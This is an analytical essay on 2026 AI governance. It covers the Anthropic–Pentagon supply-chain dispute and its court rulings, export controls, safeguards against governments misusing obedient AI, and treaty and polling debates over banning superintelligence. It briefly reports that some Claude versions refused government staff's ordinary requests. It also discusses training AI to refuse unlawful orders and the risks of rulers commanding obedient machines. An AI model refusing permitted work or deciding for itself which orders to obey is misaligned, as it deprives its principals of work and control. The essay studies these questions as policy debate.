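A Pentagon spokesman replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely limited what the department wanted to do. But a promise to stay within the law may not prevent mass surveillance. An agency that would need a warrant to demand someone's location records from a phone company may be able to buy similar records from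 a data broker, and AI could then combine millions of them into a record of where everyone goes.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

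Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March, but the department gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

The lost agreement was small for Anthropic, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the court evidence that the wider ban could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

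### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war, but eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

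The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Katsas's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He also wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, saying Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

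The courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin called the limits on the department's use purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. Katsas thought Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its terms through training. Some versions of Claude had refused government requests. In the case Lin describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

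In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

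### What each side can learn from the dispute

Critics of AGI can point out that when Anthropic, a wealthy company, refused to allow two uses of its AI, the government replaced it the same day. Even while the restrictions were in force, Anthropic relied on the department to follow them. Unlike a soldier given an order, the company might not have known if the department was using its AI in a way it had refused to allow.

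Defenders of existing institutions can answer that a federal judge ruled against the president and rejected his national security argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and the company later sold shares to the public. The government also needed Anthropic's technology. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using the company's new Mythos model in April, weeks after the department had called Anthropic a security risk.

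Thayer (2026), who supports the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to supply critical systems and keep control over lawful military uses of them. People who fear the power of developers have reason to take this seriously, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that could switch off an army's systems in wartime would have alarming power. But Anthropic had no such switch, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but she objected to the government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers as well.

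Neither ruling shows that the department was planning mass surveillance of Americans. But the case does show how slowly courts work, since the appeal was still undecided nearly nine months after the ban. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, more than seven years' worth of change would have happened in that time.

### Export controls

A government can also decide who uses a model without buying it. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos. Governments mainly use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but they can also apply to people at home. Under American rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California may be treated as having exported it.

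Developers also have fewer ways to challenge export controls. Part of Anthropic's victory in California rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by officials. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from that act, although companies can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

This shows that officials can get a leading model withdrawn, which may encourage people who want governments to restrain developers. But if officials can withdraw a model from everyone else and keep using it themselves, they have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. So whether the controls make people safer depends partly on whether they apply to the government too.

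### Safeguards when the government is the problem

Proposed safeguards against rulers misusing obedient AI work better in some cases than in others, because a government may be buying the AI, regulating the companies that make it, or breaking the law itself.

| Safeguard | If the government is the customer | If it is the regulator | If it is the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival developers | It can buy from whichever accepts its terms | It can favour or exclude particular developers | It needs only one willing supplier, but its opponents can use another |
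| AI that refuses unlawful orders | It can demand a version without refusals | It can require refusals or forbid them | It can retrain or replace the system |
| Audits | It can check that a system has no secret loyalty to the developer | It can make every developer accept inspection | It can dismiss or mislead the auditors |
| Courts and legislatures with their own AI | They can examine its contracts and records | They can review its rules faster | They still need someone to enforce their decisions |

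Rival developers are a good defence against a coup by the head of one company, because the government and the other companies would have similar systems. They are much less use against a government, which needs only one developer to agree. If five developers each independently had an 80% chance of refusing to help a ruler break the law, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 33%. By contrast, when an order needs many people to carry it out, a few refusals can stop it.

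Employees could improve these odds. The OpenAI and Google staff who supported Anthropic in court did so as individuals, and their companies could ignore them. The companies would have found it harder to ignore employees who refused to build the replacement.

### Refusing unlawful orders

A more ambitious safeguard is to train AI to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it, and that this matters most for agents that work for governments. Such agents might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people, since every copy of a well-trained model could refuse, while fear and loyalty to comrades kept most of the German policemen from doing so.

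But every copy could also comply. If 100 officials refuse an order, a ruler has to persuade or replace many of them, whereas a ruler who controls a model's training may have to retrain the model only once.

Someone worried about loss of control won't want a model to decide for itself which of its operator's orders to refuse. A model that could only decline a task and report the order to a court or another authority would reduce that worry, because it wouldn't take any other action to stop its operator.

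It may be hard to tell which orders are illegal. South Korea's Constitutional Court took about four months to decide that Yoon had broken the law, while a model would have to decide in seconds. The model could refuse in clear cases, such as an order to keep legislators from voting, and require a judge's approval in doubtful ones. A government could still break the law in many other ways, but these rules would cover many of the orders a coup depends on.

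The D.C. Circuit's ruling may let US officials label a developer a supply chain risk for training its model to refuse orders the developer considers unlawful. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, officials would only have to say that the orders were lawful. Developers probably can't solve this by themselves, but Congress could by requiring AI in the army and police to refuse clearly illegal orders, as American soldiers already must. The executive would then have to break the law to ignore the requirement.

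### Audits, courts and legislatures

The Defense Department tests each version of Claude before using it. This helps protect the government from a dishonest developer, but citizens can't learn from it what officials do with the model afterwards. To check that, auditors would need records of what officials had asked the system to do. A computer can keep a copy of every instruction, which would make those requests harder to deny than a general's spoken orders.

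The records are useful only if the auditors are independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for wrongdoing inside government departments. A judge later found that this was illegal but did not reinstate them. It would be safer to send the records to a body such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president can't dismiss.

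Courts and legislatures could use AI to read these records. They employ far fewer people than the executive does, so they may gain a great deal from cheap expert work. But they need access that the executive doesn't control. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to provide Claude to all three branches. When Trump announced his ban, the agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for federal agencies. A president could use that arrangement to cut off AI access for the judges and legislators who oversee him.

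Even with the best AI, courts and legislatures need people to carry out their decisions. The vote in Seoul to end martial law worked because soldiers had not sealed the National Assembly building and President Yoon withdrew his order a few hours later. If obedient machines had guarded the doors, AI that speeds up legal research would not have helped the legislators get in.

The most direct safeguard is therefore to deliberately keep some people necessary. A law could require officials from separate institutions to approve every arrest or use of armed machines, and could require the machines to check for those approvals before acting. This would preserve some of the protection that governments used to provide unintentionally because they needed people to carry out their orders. It would also make the police and army slower and more expensive, so a government that feared a foreign rival would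 be tempted to remove the requirement.

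## Whether AGI can be left unbuilt, and at what cost

Fear of a foreign rival is also the most common reason for thinking that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone else decides. If somebody will, the ownership objection can only be an argument about who should build it first. Even if AGI can be left unbuilt, people still have to ask how much they would lose by waiting.

### The argument that refusal is futile

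Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all paid work, argues in its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people have much less control over technology than they think. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody usually makes the next one. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones even if Bell had refused to work on them. Peoples on both sides of the Atlantic also developed farming, cities and writing without any contact with each other.

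Technologies that give their users a large advantage spread, because people who refuse them fall behind their competitors. AGI would give its users a very large advantage, so Mechanize thinks societies can speed up or delay full automation but can't prevent it.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Wiener, who had the opposite interest, also saw that other people would soon have his ideas. The argument is good evidence that one person's refusal achieves little, but weaker evidence about what governments can do. Bell needed a workshop and an assistant, while a leading AI developer needs billions of dollars, a lot of electricity and chips that very few companies can make. Governments can stop a project like that more easily than they could have stopped everyone experimenting with telegraph wires.

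"Inevitable" can also mean that something will happen eventually or that it will happen soon. Mechanize's examples mostly support the first claim. Someone who would accept AGI under different ownership only needs time to change the ownership, so a delay of thirty years might be enough even if Mechanize is right that AGI will eventually be built.

### Rivalry with China

The argument from rivalry is more specific because it gives a reason why a particular government would not stop. Sharpe (2025) argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that inevitability is "a choice, not a physical law". Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, replied that a pause by the United States alone could make a catastrophe more likely.

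If American developers are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for nine months while the Chinese continue, their lead falls to three months. When they later build something dangerous, they will have only those three months to test it before China catches up. Shulman compared a pause by one country to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He supports an international agreement, and thinks both governments could already stop their own companies if they took the danger seriously enough.

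Another commenter suggested three reasons a pause by one country might not tighten the race. The other country might get so far ahead that it could be careful without losing its lead. It might pause too, because it had less reason to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the pausing country's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman saw some truth in the third reason but still expected the gap to close.

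Shulman is probably right about a long pause by one country, but that isn't an argument against a pause by both. Barnett, one of the Mechanize researchers, went further in the same discussion and denied that developers are trapped in a race. He argued that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, and that higher incomes and better medicine would reach nearly everyone, so each developer already takes into account much of what matters to society. He thinks developers go fast because they consider the risk worth taking. If so, AGI is less inevitable than his company's essay suggests, because governments that came to think the risk was higher would have no reason to continue. His argument also assumes that people share the benefits and harms, which the ownership objection denies.

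A government that expects AGI to be obedient has a selfish reason to build it and to cheat on any treaty, which makes an agreement not to build AGI harder to reach. People who fear only what owners would do with AGI will therefore find it harder to persuade governments than people who fear that AGI would kill everyone.

### Three cases of restraint

People have left some technologies alone. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, although the United States never passed a federal ban and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. So Mechanize's argument doesn't apply to everything that people could probably make.

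But few people wanted clones. Couples who can't conceive can usually try something safer, and a country full of clones would gain no advantage over its neighbours. A clinic could attempt cloning in secret. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos, and the world learned of it only after twins had been born. The ban on cloning has lasted mostly because people would gain little by breaking it, whereas AGI would be extremely profitable.

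Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AGI because they might have given one country an advantage over another. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones as well. The 1972 treaty banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it through Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business. Western governments had suspicions, especially after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but did not learn how large the programme was until one of its directors defected in 1989.

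This is a bad precedent for any treaty that relies on trust. It is a little less bad for a treaty on AGI, because the largest data centres are visible from space, while germs can be grown in equipment that also makes vaccines. However, the Soviet Union gained very little by cheating, whereas a government that secretly built obedient AGI might gain so much that discovering the violation seventeen years later would be useless.

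The Nuclear Freeze campaign, which persuaded Lovely that people could stop AGI, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year, but neither government adopted a freeze. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors in. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now.

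Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves, since Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Union's economic troubles also mattered a great deal. The campaign shows that a mass movement can make arms control popular even when relations between the two powers are terrible. But both governments already had more than enough weapons to deter each other, so neither became vulnerable by stopping. By contrast, a government that stopped short of AGI might worry that its rival would build it first.

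| | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Nuclear arms race | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from going ahead | Small | Almost none | Large for arms makers, little for anyone else | Enormous |
| Advantage from cheating | Almost none | Small for a nuclear power | Small once both sides can retaliate | Possibly decisive |
| Ease of secrecy | One clinic could do it | Easy to hide among vaccine factories | Hard for missile silos, easier for stored warheads | Hard for large clusters, easy for copied models |
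| How outsiders would find out | A birth or a boast | Defectors and accidents | Satellites and inspectors | Satellites, electricity use, chip sales and inspectors |

Of the four, AGI offers the most profit and would give a cheat the greatest advantage, both of which make a ban harder to sustain. Cheating would be easier to detect, at least while AGI requires large clusters of chips, so a ban would have to depend on finding those clusters.

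### Counting the chips

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a treaty of this kind in Persuasion in June 2026. Countries would prohibit superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the treaty from building it. He thinks they could monitor one another because the industry depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one such centre in the United Arab Emirates.

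Satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions. Governments would therefore also need a register of chips, and inspectors or tamper-proof devices that could show how much computing had gone into any one model. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium seems wrong about training the largest models, because that takes chips in bulk. The objection is much stronger against controlling models that already exist, because inspectors can't recall copies that people have downloaded. One such model is Ergo, an open-weight Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that Jeff Bezos unveiled on 1 December 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*.

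A more serious problem is that training takes less computing power as methods improve. Suppose AGI would take 100,000 chips running for three months, and the number of chips needed halves every year. After five years it would take about 3,000 chips, and after ten years about 100, which would fit in one room. A fixed limit on cluster size would soon be useless, so governments would have to keep lowering it, and each time they would have more sites to inspect. Miotti admits that within a few years a project might become too small to monitor, and concludes that governments should act before then.

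A ban would slow this down without stopping it. Researchers discover many of the better methods by running large experiments, which the treaty could forbid. But chip makers would still improve chips for games, weather forecasts and ordinary AI. The treaty would probably delay AGI, perhaps by ten or twenty years, rather than prevent it permanently.

The narrow supply chain may not last either. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, which gives China a reason to make its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, no treaty could work without inspectors in China.

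Miotti claims that "no country has an interest" in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower every government. That is convincing if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, as he believes. But his treaty would have to be stricter to meet the ownership objection, because a government might sincerely support a ban on machines nobody can control and still want an obedient machine that can do every job.

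### Whether enforcement would concentrate power

Some people who fear concentrated power also fear a ban on AGI, because someone would have to decide which computers people may use and punish those who disobey. How bad this would be depends mostly on how many people inspectors would have to watch. If AGI needs 100,000 chips, they could watch a few hundred data centres owned by large companies, which is less intrusive than tax collection. If it needs 100 chips, they would have to watch many thousands of businesses and universities. If it ever ran on a good home computer, enforcing the ban would take the kind of surveillance that critics want to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan are right to worry about that last case, but their objection is much weaker now.

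It also matters whether the ban applies to the government that enforces it. Export controls can leave officials with a system that nobody else may use. A ban that covered the army and the intelligence agencies would give officials power over data centres but not AGI, which is the greater danger. Governments would be tempted to exempt defence research, which is how the Soviet Union would have described Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, if questioned.

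The countries that already lead in chips would enforce an international ban on AGI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and India has long complained that this is unfair. A treaty on AGI could avoid that complaint because nobody has AGI yet. But a country that already had very capable models would lose less by stopping than a country that had none.

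A ban would therefore concentrate some power, but probably less than AGI would, if it covers governments and expires or needs renewal before enforcing it requires inspectors to search people's homes.

### What a year's delay would cost

Waiting also has victims, because everyone now alive is going to die, mostly of ageing and disease, and superintelligence might prevent that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In one of the paper's examples, people have about 40 years left on average but would live for about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy young adult. The average person could then expect slightly more years of life with superintelligence than without it, even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

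That example compares having superintelligence now with never having it. Deciding when to build it requires a different calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If AGI would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.73% × *s* of everyone alive. Universal death would kill 100%, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces that risk by more than 0.73 percentage points × *s*.

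| Share of deaths AGI would prevent (*s*) | Deaths from a year's delay | Reduction in risk that would justify one year | Reduction that would justify ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |

If cures would come ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year would still delay every cure by a year, so the time needed to test new medicines gives little reason to think *s* is small. A better reason is that narrower AI tools might prevent many of the same deaths, and *s* should include only the deaths that AGI would prevent and those tools wouldn't. The sum also slightly overstates the harm of delay, because AGI would save nobody if it killed everyone first.

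How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the risk is 20%, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year removes 2 percentage points, far more than the 0.73 points lost by waiting a year if AGI would prevent every death. Each later year removes less, so people should wait about ten years in that case, or about seventeen if AGI would prevent half of all deaths. But if safety work removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year would remove 0.2 points, and waiting would not be worthwhile in either case.

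Bostrom thinks safety work will be most useful once developers have a system to study. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he recommends getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan relies on a developer pausing when the rewards are closest, and developers' record with self-imposed limits gives little reason to expect that unless a law requires it.

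He counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would only make some of them wait for AGI. But never building AGI would be a great loss even to people alive now. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, then at today's death rate, fifty years without it would mean 1.5 billion preventable deaths, equal to the expected deaths from an 18% risk of killing everyone alive today. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends on AGI posing a large risk that more time would not reduce.

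### If only some people benefit, or nobody dies

This calculation assumes that everyone would get the cures. If AGI prevented half of all deaths among people who could get its medicines, but only a fifth of the world could get them, a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths instead of 30 million. Reducing the risk by 0.07 percentage points would then be enough to justify the delay. The rest of the world would face the full risk and receive none of the benefit, so they would have no selfish reason to accept any risk.

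The history of HIV drugs suggests that poorer people would eventually get most of the cures. A year of treatment cost over $10,000 in 2000, and within about a decade generic versions cost poor countries under $200. But millions of Africans died of AIDS before they could afford the drugs. Others got them partly because activists and foreign governments paid for them or put pressure on the manufacturers.

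Lasting domination is harder to compare with disease because people would survive it. One way is to assume that being ruled for life by an unaccountable owner of AGI is some fraction as bad as dying, such as a quarter. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay is then justified if it reduces the risk of domination by more than about 1.5 percentage points (0.37 ÷ 0.25), four times the reduction needed when the danger is universal death.

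Domination could also harm people who aren't born yet. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a regime that lasted eighty years would rule roughly 10 billion more people. If they count equally, the required reduction falls to a little over 0.6 points. It would be much smaller for someone who thinks domination is nearly as bad as death, and much larger for someone who would readily accept a dictator in exchange for a cure for cancer.

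Lovely's objection to a pause button applies here too, since a delay makes domination less likely only if people use it to pass laws, spread ownership or set up independent inspectors. A delay could make domination more likely if it let a more repressive government take the lead.

### What voters say

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but whether they want to stop it depends on the question they are asked. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". In September, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters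 Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

Very few of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News/YouGov survey taken on 16–18 September wanted AI stopped completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). But in another study, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The two results are compatible if people distinguish AI in general from superintelligence.

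In September 2023, 63% of American voters already wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The figure comes from a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The poll also tested five versions of the argument that America should get superintelligence before China does, and most people rejected each one. People seem to like the idea of beating China when asked about AI in general, but to like it less when asked about superintelligence.

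More Americans see a high risk of the harms behind the ownership objection, such as job losses and inequality, than of extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase inequality, and 33% that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll didn't ask people whether they would give up AGI's possible cures, so it is weak evidence about whether voters would accept a ban that clearly meant losing them.

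### The bill in Congress

The bill in the September poll came from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary, propose these measures:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Developers would have to pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules for reviewing it.
- The agency would monitor leading systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
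- People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
- The government would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The name is misleading, because the summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI, and it might cover some models already on sale, depending on how broad the range has to be. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes only systems that exceed people in most domains. The difference matters because a machine that only matched an accountant could still take her job.

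Casar makes both arguments when he warns about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Sanders mostly warns about extinction. Sanders's two bills also partly conflict. One would create a wealth fund that makes the public half-owner of the AI companies, but the value of the fund's shares depends partly on investors' hopes for the product that the other bill would prohibit.

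The ban had little chance in the Republican Congress in September, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

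Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can declare one, but that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him next time. That majority includes many Democrats who have not endorsed a ban. The bill would also need two-thirds of each house to override a veto by Trump, who opposes slowing down because of China. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029, though a large vote for it could make a weaker law easier to pass.

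### Wang and the "default path"

Some of the people building superintelligence now deny that it is inevitable. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that people could hardly expect to control an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave the "default path".

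He added the next day that "this path is not inevitable" and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted developers to use most of their compute to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Wang's statement weakens Mechanize's argument a little, because he knows the industry well and has a commercial reason to call its products unstoppable. But The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, complained that Wang didn't promise a slowdown at Meta or ask for a law. Fithian wants developers to stop training new leading models immediately, and he wants negotiations with China to make the halt international.

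Other developers were slightly more specific. Phillips reports that at the end of November Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve its successors. Phillips also reports that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how clever superintelligence becomes compared with people. By the calculation above, a six-week delay would lead to at most about 7 million deaths, so it is easy to justify, because it needs to reduce the risk of everyone dying by only about 0.08 percentage points. But six weeks is far too short for anyone to change who owns AGI.

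### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the warning channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

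After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such a rule addresses the fear of rulers with obedient machines only slightly, because one person commanding a million drones would comply with it. Bessent also said that American developers needed to keep their lead.

None of this limits what either country may build. Small agreements have sometimes come before larger ones. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and, within two months, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before. The Shenzhen meeting produced few concrete results, according to analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and a new American rule restricting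 China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day. A treaty like Miotti's would require each government to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and neither has offered to.
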